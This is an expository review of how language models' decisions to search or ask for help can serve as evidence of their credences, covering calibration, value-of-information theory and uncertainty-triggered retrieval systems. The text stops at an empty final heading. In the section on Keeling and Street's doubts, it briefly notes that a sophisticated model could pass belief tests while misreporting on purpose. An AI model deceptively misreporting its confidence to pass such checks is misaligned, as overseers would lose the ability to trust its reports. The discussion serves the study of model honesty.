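# Information seeking as evidence of what language models believe, and how strongly

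## Credence and the argument from information seeking

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers now connect many of them to search engines, databases and other models, and often let the model decide whether to use these before it answers. This decision matters in practice because needless searches waste time and money, while skipping a needed search leaves errors uncorrected. The decision may also be evidence of doubt. A person who checks a phone number before dialling probably doubts her memory of it, and researchers have begun to ask whether the same is true of a model that searches.

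*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) draws its sample item from a set of hard factual questions. The item asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010, and the right answer is "Sugeno". Suppose a model gets this question along with a search tool, and it searches. It may be unsure who won, but it may also search whenever a question contains a proper name and a year, or search for everything because searching carries no penalty. If it had answered without searching, it might have been confident, or it might have treated the penalty for searching as too high. A single search is therefore very weak evidence of what the model believes, and a pattern of searches over many questions, with penalties an experimenter controls, could be stronger evidence.

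### Credences and confidence scores

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Sugeno won thinks it somewhat more likely than not. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, define credences as mental states that combine with desires to explain what a person does. Nobody can observe a credence directly, in a person or in a model, so researchers estimate a model's credences using confidence scores, which are numbers they take from the model. Four kinds of score are common, and Keeling and Street illustrate three of them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

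The simplest measure of credence is a stated percentage. A researcher asks how confident the model is, and it replies "75%". Another measure is agreement among samples. Models normally pick each token by a weighted lottery, so the same question can produce different answers. If a researcher asks who directed the film a hundred times, 95 answers of Fincher suggest a credence in Fincher near 0.95, while 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Quentin Tarantino suggest about 0.4. Token probability uses the lottery weights directly. If the model gives the token "True" a weight of 75% when someone asks it to judge the sentence, the score is 0.75. The last measure uses a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as confidence, from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

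These scores can disagree, so "the model's confidence" is ambiguous unless we specify which score we mean. Kumaran and colleagues collected token probabilities and verbal ratings from four models on the same multiple-choice questions, and found that the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each score helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

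Researchers judge a confidence score by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are correct, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones across all thresholds. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Score A is 0.60 on every question, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to look up. Score B is 0.99 on the 60 right answers and 0.85 on the 40 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, averaging 0.93 against an accuracy of 0.60, but looking up every answer scored below 0.9 would catch every error.

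Expected calibration error, the standard measure of calibration, groups answers by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. It is 0 for A, and for B it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.85, or about 0.35. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A, which is no better than chance, and 1 for B. A rescaling that keeps the scores in order can repair B's calibration without changing its AUROC.

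If a model searches on exactly the 40 questions it would otherwise get wrong, something in it distinguishes those questions from the rest. But the searches alone don't show whether that something corresponds to a credence of 0.85 or 0.10. To infer a number, an observer has to vary how much the model gives up to get help, or how reliable the help is, and find the point at which the model stops seeking it.

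### Why choices, when a model can just say how sure it is

A stated percentage is easy to collect, but its link to anything else is uncertain. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that it may be "simply an individual text output disconnected from any other output or decision", and that later training may distort the probabilities a model states. Keeling and Street similarly worry that a model could say "about 80% sure" in the right places by imitation, because models learn to mimic human language and humans use the phrase in recognisable circumstances. A model that did this could even be well calibrated.

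A search, by contrast, uses up time or points and changes the information the model has. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' actions carry information that their stated probabilities leave out. In four diagnostic tasks, they had models state the probability that a patient had a condition and then, in a separate conversation, diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captured all the information the model was using, also knowing the action would not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. On their statistical test, the action improved predictions in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding it cut prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

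So a model's stated probabilities leave something out, though less in stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains (screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social-science experiments). Some prompts asked for probabilities, others for decisions or bets. They fitted a single hidden number to each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief. In the best models, one stated percentage recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. This weakens the general case for preferring choices to stated probabilities as evidence of belief. But it gives little reason to trust the stated probabilities where there is a particular reason to doubt them, for instance after training that rewards a modest tone.

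Choices can also be misleading evidence of credence. A tool call is text too, and a developer can train a model to produce one when it sees a date as easily as to say "80%". A deduction of points in a prompt may not matter to a model either, and Yamin and colleagues remark that it is difficult to give a model credible incentives. But an experimenter can vary the penalty for seeking help, or the reliability of that help, and test whether the choice changes in the direction we would expect if a credence lies behind it. Novel tasks help as well. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses unfamiliar games in which a model has to express what it knows about its own knowledge through arbitrary new responses, so memorised self-descriptions are of little use.

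### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from seeking to credence needs four premises:

1. The model has the option of seeking information and can grasp what it costs and how reliable it is.
2. The model seeks information more often when its confidence is lower.
3. Nothing else, such as the look or the topic of the question, explains that pattern.
4. The confidence state causes the choice.

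If all four hold, the model has a state that functions as a credence. This conclusion is only about what the state does, so it leaves open whether the state amounts to metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge. Published studies have reached different conclusions on that question, according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026).

Premise 1 is needed because choices depend on costs as well as beliefs. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, a medical agent that fails to ask a patient a follow-up question may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat the question as a burden on the patient. Its behavior is the same in both cases, and knowing that the model has read the stated cost is not enough to tell them apart. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports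 tests of seven open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. All seven could identify the stated cost of consulting an expert at least 97% of the time. But when they had to use the accuracies and the cost to select the action with the higher expected score, they succeeded on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, compared with 50% for always picking the same action. With both expected scores written out, they succeeded on 83.4% to 99.7%. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, so some of their errors may reflect arithmetic they had no room to do. Still, for a model in that condition, premise 1 is at best half true, because the model can identify the cost but does not weigh it properly.

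Premise 2 requires the researcher to measure confidence separately, using a prompt with no option to seek information, because the decision whether to seek can otherwise affect the score. For example, when Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to withhold answers below a given level of confidence, its token probabilities reflected that instruction. You and colleagues took confidence scores from a separate answer-only prompt and found that all seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. When waiting carried no penalty, the models asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of questions in their least confident tenth, and on 0% to 52.0% in their most confident tenth.

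Such a correlation can arise even if the model never consults its confidence. Suppose a model has learned to look up award winners and dates. Its token probabilities may well run low on those same questions, so it would satisfy premise 2 without using its confidence. To rule this out (premise 3), Kumaran and colleagues predicted GPT-4o's abstentions from its confidence together with three alternatives: the difficulty of the question, the ease of retrieving relevant text, and ten components summarising the question's wording and topic. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of the others. In the Delegate Game of *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, prior uncertainty also predicted most models' decisions after controls for surface features. This is fairly strong evidence, though statistical controls cover only the alternatives that researchers thought to include. Abstaining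 is also not quite the same as seeking information. In one phase of the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, but no advice followed.

Premise 4 is needed because even perfect controls leave open the possibility that confidence and choice are two effects of one cause, with neither acting on the other. Finding out requires an intervention. Kumaran and colleagues took Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and found a direction in its activations that separated high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones. At the strongest setting, pushing the activations along that direction lowered abstention to 7.0%, and pushing them the opposite way raised it to 66.5%. However, they ranked the trials by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction may partly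 encode the inclination to abstain. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that something inside the network controls the choice, but less conclusively that this something is confidence.

### "When unsure" and "only when unsure"

A model that seeks information *when* it is unsure does so in every case where it is unsure, whereas a model that seeks information *only when* it is unsure never does so when it is sure. People confuse these two claims, but either can be true without the other.

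An observer who infers doubt from a search must assume that the model searches only when it is unsure, while one who infers confidence from the absence of a search must assume that it searches whenever it is unsure. Suppose a model is unsure on 40 questions out of 100. If it searches on all 100, it searches whenever it is unsure, but a search is no evidence of doubt, because the chance that the model is unsure stays at 40%. If it searches on only 5 of the 40, a search is conclusive evidence of doubt, but the absence of a search barely lowers the chance that the model is unsure, from 40% to 37% (35 of the remaining 95 questions).

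Premise 2 requires only that a model seek information more often as its confidence falls, and this can be true even if its searches are almost no evidence of doubt. Suppose a model is unsure about 40 questions and sure about 60, and searches on 36 of the unsure ones and 45 of the sure ones. Its search rates are 90% and 75%, so premise 2 holds. But only 36 of its 81 searches, or 44%, are on questions it is unsure about, and such questions make up 40% of the total. Something like this happens in practice. You et al. deducted a tenth of a point each time Qwen3-32B consulted an expert. In its most confident tenth of questions, the model asked on 83.9% of trials, where a model maximising its expected score would have asked on at most 4.9%. Across the whole range of confidence, it still asked more often when it was less confident.

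### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street make three claims about attributing credences to language models. Their semantic claim is that scientists who do this generally mean it literally, as something true or false of the model. One reason they give is that researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated speaker, and this distinction would be pointless if models had no confidence to report. Their metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, although the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict from a network's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, so the network holds information about truth. But a state that carries this information need not be a belief or come in degrees.

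The epistemic claim is the sceptical one, that even if models have credences, the usual scores may not track them. A percentage stated by a model is a single sample, and another sample could have been different. Agreement among samples depends on the user's settings, such as the temperature, which makes the probabilities of the possible outputs more or less even. Keeling and Street think that neutral settings exist, but object that nobody has explained why a credence should show up in the spread of answers.

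Token probabilities have a different problem, because a credence attaches to a proposition rather than a token. Suppose someone asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives "Yes" 0.50, "sure" and "absolutely" a combined 0.10, and "No" 0.20, with the rest going to other tokens. Taking 0.50 as the credence ignores the synonyms. Adding them gives 0.60, but then assent and denial together come to only 0.80. Dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives 0.75. *Are language models rational?* (2024) in effect proposes this last calculation, which compares how likely the model is to assent with how likely it is to dissent and sets other responses aside. Keeling and Street reject a rule of this form because it sets aside responses such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. Rephrasing the question also shifts the probabilities.

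This scepticism threatens premise 2 most directly. If the score does not track a credence, then the finding that models seek more information when less confident is only a correlation between two kinds of output. The same problem affects premise 4, because experimenters use these scores to find the internal state they manipulate, and premise 3, because its controls use them too. Premise 1 is largely unaffected. One of the objections does not apply to the choice to seek information, since nobody has to convert "probably" into a number to tell whether a model searched. Other objections still apply. You and colleagues, for example, count a model as asking for help when the token for consulting has a higher probability than the token for any answer, and a change of wording can affect that comparison too.

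How much this weakens the argument depends on what one means by a credence. Keeling and Street contrast their mentalist reading, on which credences are real states that cause behavior, with a behaviourist one common in economics, on which a credence is whatever number makes sense of an agent's consistent choices. A behaviourist can stop at premise 3 and cite Smolin and Wilder's results. For the more capable models, the numbers they inferred from some responses correctly ordered other, unseen responses in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. A mentalist also needs premise 4. Yamin and colleagues, whose tests also use only outputs, describe passing as closer to failing to falsify the reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting on purpose.

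## The value of information

An observer who wants to infer an agent's credence from its decision to seek help needs a theory of how an agent with a given credence ought to decide. On the standard theory, an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The value of information is how much learning it before choosing raises expected utility, ignoring any utility the agent loses by getting it. Information is worth getting when its value exceeds that loss.

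### One question and one source

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a correct answer and loses L points for a wrong one. It has credence p in its own best answer. It can also pay k points to consult a source that is right with probability a, in which case it submits the source's answer in place of its own. Its expected scores are:

- answering alone: p − (1 − p)L
- consulting: a − (1 − a)L − k

The difference in favour of consulting is (a − p)(1 + L) − k, so consulting pays when

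a − p > k/(1 + L)

Before subtracting the price, the source's answer is worth (a − p)(1 + L) if a is greater than p. Otherwise it is worth nothing, since the model can do at least as well by keeping its own answer. The factor is 1 + L because replacing a wrong answer with a right one earns a point and avoids losing L.

Take a model with a credence of 0.7 and a source that is right 90% of the time:

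| Price k | Loss L | Answering alone | Consulting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Consult |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Answer alone |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Consult |

The model's credence is the same in every row. An observer who saw the choices but didn't know the scoring might wrongly conclude that its confidence had risen and then fallen.

### Finding the credence from the prices

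An observer who knows a, k and L but not p can use the same inequality to put bounds on p. Let a = 0.9 and L = 0. If the model consults at a price of 0.15, then 0.9 − p is more than 0.15, so p is below 0.75. If it declines at a price of 0.20, then 0.9 − p is at most 0.20, so p is at least 0.70. Together, the two choices place the model's credence between 0.70 and 0.75 without anyone asking how sure it is. Intermediate prices would narrow the range. Each price needs a separate conversation, because seeing the source's answer changes the credence the observer wants to measure.

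The experimenter can also hold the price fixed and vary the source's accuracy. If a model will pay 0.1 to consult a source with accuracy 0.85 but not one with accuracy 0.80, its credence is again between 0.70 and 0.75. If the two methods gave very different ranges for the same question, we should doubt that either had measured a credence.

Varying L, the loss for a wrong answer, gives another check. With a = 0.9, a model whose credence is 0.72 should give up at most 0.18 points to ask when L = 0 and at most 0.36 when L = 1. Suppose its limits are instead 0.13 and 0.31. A credence of 0.72 combined with a fixed reluctance to ask, equivalent to 0.05 points, fits both limits exactly, while no single credence fits both on its own. In Yamin and colleagues' medical example, changing the penalty for a wrong diagnosis could separate overconfidence from a reluctance to burden the patient.

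### What the inference assumes

The calculation assumes that the model's utility is linear in points, that the model believes the stated accuracy, and that it replaces its own answer with the source's. Each assumption can be false, and the resulting errors can be large.

Utility is linear in points if every point is worth the same. A model might instead care only about finishing each question with a positive score. With L = 0, a credence of 0.7 and a source that is right 90% of the time, it would consult the source even if doing so deducted 0.8 points. A right answer would still leave it with 0.2 points, and consulting raises its chance of a positive score from 0.7 to 0.9. The observer, assuming linear utility, would put its credence below 0.1. Testing a full range of deductions would reveal the mistake, because on any question where its credence is below 0.9, this model consults at every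 deduction below 1 point and at none above it.

A model's disbelief in the stated accuracy is harder to detect, because its choices show only the gap between its credence and the accuracy it attributes to the source. If the experimenter states an accuracy of 0.9 but a model with a credence of 0.65 assumes 0.8, it will stop buying at a price of 0.15, and the observer will infer a credence of 0.75. Changing k or L doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. The experimenter has to measure the model's trust separately, for instance by letting it choose between the source's answer for free and a guaranteed payment. With L = 0, a model that prefers the source's answer to 0.75 points but not to 0.85 treats the source as 75% to 85% accurate.

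The assumption about replacement fails when the model can combine the source's answer with what it already knows. Suppose a question has four options, and the model has ruled out two and has credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in the others. The source is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. If the source names an option the model has ruled out, the model should ignore it and choose the option it thinks most likely. This raises its expected accuracy to about 0.947, so with L = 0 the source is worth 0.247 points to it, compared with 0.2 on the simple formula. If the model gives up 0.24 points for the source's answer, the observer will put its credence below 0.66 when it is really 0.7. The simple formula fits a search engine even less well, because a search engine returns documents from which the model has to work out an answer, and retrieved text sometimes lowers accuracy.

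### Good's theorem on free evidence

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for an agent that updates its credences rationally, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose we know that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, along with many other facts about the race. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the news about the jockey and another relative to everything we know. On the view Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is unclear why we should bet using the better-informed one.

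Good's answer is that decisions based on more evidence have an expected utility at least as high as decisions based on less. A question with two possible answers illustrates why. The model has a credence of 0.7 in its own answer, the source is right 90% of the time, and L = 0. Each cell below shows the probability that both the source gives the response in that column and the act in that row is correct.

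| | Source agrees | Source disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep own answer | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Switch to the other answer | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

A model that chooses without looking has to pick one row, and the better row is worth 0.70. A model that looks first can pick the best cell in each column, which gives 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. The gain is 0.20, as the formula for one question predicts. Looking first can't give a lower total than the best row, because the best cell in each column is at least as large as that row's cell.

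The full proof has the same structure. For each act j and possible observation e, let f(j, e) be the sum, over all hypotheses h, of P(h) × P(e given h) × the utility of j if h is true. Then

Σₑ maxⱼ f(j, e) ≥ maxⱼ Σₑ f(j, e)

The left side is the expected utility of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing immediately. They are equal when the same act is best whatever the agent observes. For instance, if the source in the table were right only 60% of the time, keeping the original answer would be best in both columns, so consulting the source would be worth nothing.

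Ramsey wrote a version of this argument in the 1920s, before Good, but it was published long after his death, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). He considers a graph of the expected utility of the best available act against the agent's credence. The curve sags in the middle because an agent chooses better when it is nearer to certainty. Evidence may push the credence up or down, but the agent expects these movements to cancel out, so the average height of the curve after looking is at least its height before. Torsell finds a related argument about repeated bets in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who had read some of Ramsey's other work.

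The theorem also covers evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, as reading a web page usually does. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, the theorem holds if the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. Roughly, this means that if the agent supposes it will end up with a credence of 0.8 in some proposition, its credence on that supposition is already 0.8.

Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change the facts. He describes a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. A software agent makes the same mistake if it runs a command to find out whether the command deletes files. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of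 whatever he observes. The prisoner would be right to refuse free evidence, and so would a model that expected to be misled by its search results.

The theorem also depends on the decision theory. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what the act is evidence for, even if the act doesn't cause it. Skyrms applies this theory to a variant of Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would decline a free look inside the opaque box, because she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Trivia questions don't have this structure, so the exception matters little for experiments that use them.

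Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restrictions. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, argues that the principle is too weak even where it holds, because it ranks free evidence above no evidence but doesn't rank more informative evidence above less informative evidence. For language models, I think the most doubtful requirement is correct updating. Good's theorem describes what a rational agent would gain by searching, but whether a particular model gains anything is an empirical question.

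### Howard's theory and the value of perfect information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed how to calculate the monetary value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He objected to measuring the importance of information by probabilities alone, the way Claude Shannon's theory of communication does. On that measure, losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally likely. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make a similar objection to choosing clarifying questions by information gain.

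In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then asks what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal one of the unknown numbers. Knowing its own cost would raise its expected profit to 28/96, so that information is worth 1/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid would raise it to 54/96, so that information is worth 27/96.

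The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of the company's possible costs, yet knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. The company can do more with the rival's bid, because it can then bid just below its rival or stay out if the rival's bid is too low. So the amount of uncertainty is a poor guide to how much an agent should pay to remove it.

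No source can be worth more than perfect information, which for a single question is worth (1 − p)(1 + L). So if a model gives up k points for any information, its credence can be no higher than 1 − k/(1 + L). With L = 0, giving up 0.15 points means a credence of at most 0.85. This limit is looser than the 0.75 above, but it holds whatever the model believes about the source's accuracy and however it combines the source's answer with its own. It still assumes that the model's utility is linear in points and that the model doesn't like asking for its own sake. Declining sets no comparable limit, since the model may simply think the source is useless, so it is weaker evidence of confidence than buying information is of doubt.

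Howard also found that knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the values of knowing each one alone, 28/96. The difference can be much greater. If a model needs a company's revenue and its number of employees to work out revenue per employee, finding only one of them may be worth nothing. An observer who judged each search separately would then wrongly call the first one wasteful.

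*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that looks only one step ahead to decide when an agent should question its user. A language model states probabilities for what the user might want, predicts the possible replies to a question, and estimates its probabilities again after each reply. A program then calculates how much each question would improve the expected utility of the final action and subtracts the cost of asking. The agent asks the best question if the result is positive. A question that is useful only as preparation for another would fail this test, which is a difficulty for methods that look only one step ahead.

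### When searching and doubt come apart

A model's choice to search is weak evidence of doubt when searching carries no penalty. If k = 0 and the source is right 99.5% of the time, a model should search at a credence of 0.3 and also at 0.99, so a search shows only that its credence is below 0.995. Declining would be more informative, because it suggests that the model is either very confident or deterred by something else. The deterrent may be one that the experimenter didn't intend, for instance if training has discouraged long responses. A hidden deterrent of this kind could explain why one model that You and colleagues tested usually declined penalty-free help, even when it was least confident, but so could distrust of the expert or a failure to maximise its score.

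An unsure model gains nothing by searching where no answer can be found. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads tomorrow, and the same credence that a particular team won last night's match. No website can help predict the coin toss, so searching for it is worth nothing. A news site that is right 99% of the time about the match is worth 0.49 points when L = 0. It therefore makes sense for the model to look up only the match, though it is equally unsure about both. An observer who assumed that the model didn't search because it was confident would be wrong about the coin. Similarly, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that an unsure assistant may do better to act straight away if its user can easily correct it afterwards, because the correction will provide the information anyway.

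A highly confident model may still have reason to search when an error would be serious. If a source is right 99% of the time and consulting it deducts 0.1 points, a model should consult it at any credence below 0.89 when a wrong answer carries no penalty, and at any credence below 0.98 when a wrong answer deducts 9 points. So a model that checks a drug dose at a credence of 0.95 but answers a trivia question at 0.90 without checking may be applying the same rule to both.

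A fixed confidence threshold can't make this adjustment. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game that combined animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, while the best-tuned confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all their tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is good evidence that a model's stated probabilities can support sensible decisions about when to ask. But the program weighed the stakes against the penalties, so the result doesn't show that a model would weigh them this way on its own.

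## Retrieval triggered by an uncertainty score

From 2022 to 2024, engineers built many "adaptive retrieval" systems, in which a separate program, rather than the language model, controls when to look something up. The program computes a score for each question or sentence, compares it with a threshold, and fetches documents if the score suggests the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Retrieval triggered by an uncertainty score is a refinement of retrieval-augmented generation. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection such as Wikipedia with the user's question, puts the best-matching passages before the question, and has the model answer. The basic version searches once per question, and other versions search again at fixed intervals, such as after each sentence. Adaptive systems skip some of these searches. This saves time and computation, and it can also prevent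 errors, because retrieved text sometimes makes a model's answers worse.

### When retrieval lowers accuracy

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on a new set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, ranging from famous to obscure. The model answered each question once without retrieval and once with the top Wikipedia paragraph from a search. The paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of questions, and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The model was right both times on 24% and wrong both times on 49%. Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%. A perfect trigger, which retrieved only when it helped, would have raised it to 51%.

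Retrieval seems to cause errors mostly when the search fails to find the answer. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that the model answered correctly only with retrieval, but for only 14% of those it answered correctly only without it.

On some kinds of question, retrieval lowers accuracy overall. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a GPT-3.5 model on yes/no questions that need everyday reasoning, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Searching once per question lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%.

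By Good's theorem, free evidence should not hurt a rational agent on average. Even a good source can mislead on a single question, but a drop in average accuracy over a whole set of questions is harder to reconcile with the theorem. An agent that knew how often the search failed would disregard many of the paragraphs and do no worse on average than without them. So if these drops in accuracy aren't chance, the models were not updating as the theorem requires. The decision to search should then depend on the model's accuracy after reading the documents, which may be lower than its unaided accuracy.

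### Triggers that look only at the question

Mallen and colleagues' own trigger uses Wikipedia page views and no information about the model's state. They found that models more often answered correctly about entities whose pages had more views. For davinci-003, the correlation between page views (on a logarithmic scale) and correct answers was roughly 0.4. Their system therefore retrieved only for entities with page views below a threshold. For each type of question, such as who directed a film, they chose the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy on a development set.

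The best version combined retrieved paragraphs with background passages that the model wrote. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. With a keyword search engine, davinci-003 needed retrieval on only 40% of questions.

This trigger treats two films with the same number of page views identically, even if the model is certain who directed one and is guessing about the other. An observer who saw only the searches would still find that most of them were for questions the model tended to get wrong. Premise 3 of the argument from seeking to credence has to rule out this kind of pattern, and here we know that a property of the question produced it.

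Adaptive-RAG, a system from 2024, replaces the page-view count with a trained classifier. According to *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), the system's developers ran every training question through three strategies: no retrieval, one retrieval, and repeated retrieval between reasoning steps. They labelled each question with the strategy that produced a right answer with the fewest retrievals. They also added labels by assuming that questions from simple datasets need one retrieval and questions from complex datasets need several. They trained T5-large, a small language model, to predict the label from the question. The labels depend partly on what the answering model gets right, so the classifier can learn which kinds of question that model tends to get wrong without retrieval. But the classifier assigns each new question a strategy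 before the answering model has processed it.

### Triggers that read the model's draft

Jiang and colleagues' system, FLARE, uses the model's token probabilities. It writes an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without retrieved text.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence.
3. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a search query. It either deletes the low-probability tokens or has another model write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer.
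4. The system puts the documents it finds in front of the user's question, and the model writes the sentence again.

Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" but assigns a low probability to the university's name. Searching for the whole sentence might return pages about Pennsylvania, so a search for which university Biden attended is more likely to lead to the correct answer, the University of Delaware.

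On a set of questions that require two facts, FLARE gave exactly the right answer 51.0% of the time, compared with 39.4% with a single retrieval and 28.2% with none. Most of its advantage over earlier systems that searched repeatedly came from better queries rather than from choosing when to search. When Jiang and colleagues searched at every sentence, accuracy was 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with a draft of the next sentence. That gain of 9.8 points is most of FLARE's 12-point advantage.

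The yes/no questions are better evidence for the trigger. FLARE scored 77.3% on them, compared with 72.9% without retrieval, but its accuracy dropped once θ was high enough to cause retrieval on more than half the sentences. If low token probabilities were unrelated to missing knowledge, we would expect retrieving on some sentences to score roughly between retrieving on none and retrieving on all. Scoring higher than both suggests that the probabilities helped pick out the sentences that needed retrieval.

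Still, a low token probability is an imperfect sign of doubt about a fact. A model might be certain where Biden studied but divide its probability evenly between "attended", "went to", "studied at" and "graduated from". With θ at 0.4, the system would search because of the verb. Keeling and Street raised this problem with synonyms. If the model had firmly learned the wrong university, the system would not search.

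Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to make the trigger more selective by multiplying three numbers for each token:

score = entropy × attention × filter

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token, so it is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability. Attention measures how much the network uses this token when processing later ones, and the system takes the highest value from any later token. The filter is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for everything else.

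Suppose the model is evenly split between two universities. The entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, so if the highest attention is 0.5, the score is about 0.35. An even split between four verbs has a higher entropy, about 1.39, but if later tokens barely depend on the verb and the highest attention is 0.1, the score is only about 0.14. A threshold of 0.2 would trigger a search for the university but not for the verb. When a search is triggered, the system builds its query from the earlier words that the uncertain token attends to most, cuts the text off at that token, and has the model continue with the new documents.

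This makes sense as a rule for deciding when to search, since the value of information depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much it would matter. But it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of confidence, because a high score may come from slight uncertainty about an influential word.

### Triggers that compare several answers

*SEAKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's uncertainty from its internal activations. The system has the model generate 20 continuations of the same text and records the activations in a middle layer at the end of each one. It treats each set of activations as a vector and measures how much the vectors differ in direction, using the determinant of the matrix of their inner products. For two vectors of length 1 whose inner product is c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are at right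 angles. The actual calculation adds a small correction. The system searches if the result exceeds a threshold, which Yao and colleagues tuned on a sample of training questions.

This is a form of agreement among samples, but it compares internal states instead of words, so it should less often count two phrasings of one answer as a disagreement. The system also uses the score to choose among documents, trying each of the top three and keeping the one that leaves the model least uncertain. On three datasets of questions that require several facts, it beat DRAGIN by 6.0, 5.5 and 0.6 points. Yao and colleagues found that choosing and combining documents in this way contributed more to performance than choosing when to search. Reducing uncertainty does not always improve accuracy, because a document that clearly states a falsehood may leave a model very certain.

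Rowen, another method from 2024, measures disagreement between languages and between models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe three versions. One rephrases a question in English and Chinese and compares the model's answers, another compares the model's answers with those of a second model, and a hybrid adds the two scores. Disagreement between languages may reflect instability in one model's beliefs, but two models can disagree without either being in doubt. If one is certain that a film came out in 1994 and the other is certain that it came out in 1996, at least one is wrong and a search is worthwhile.

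### A comparison of 35 methods

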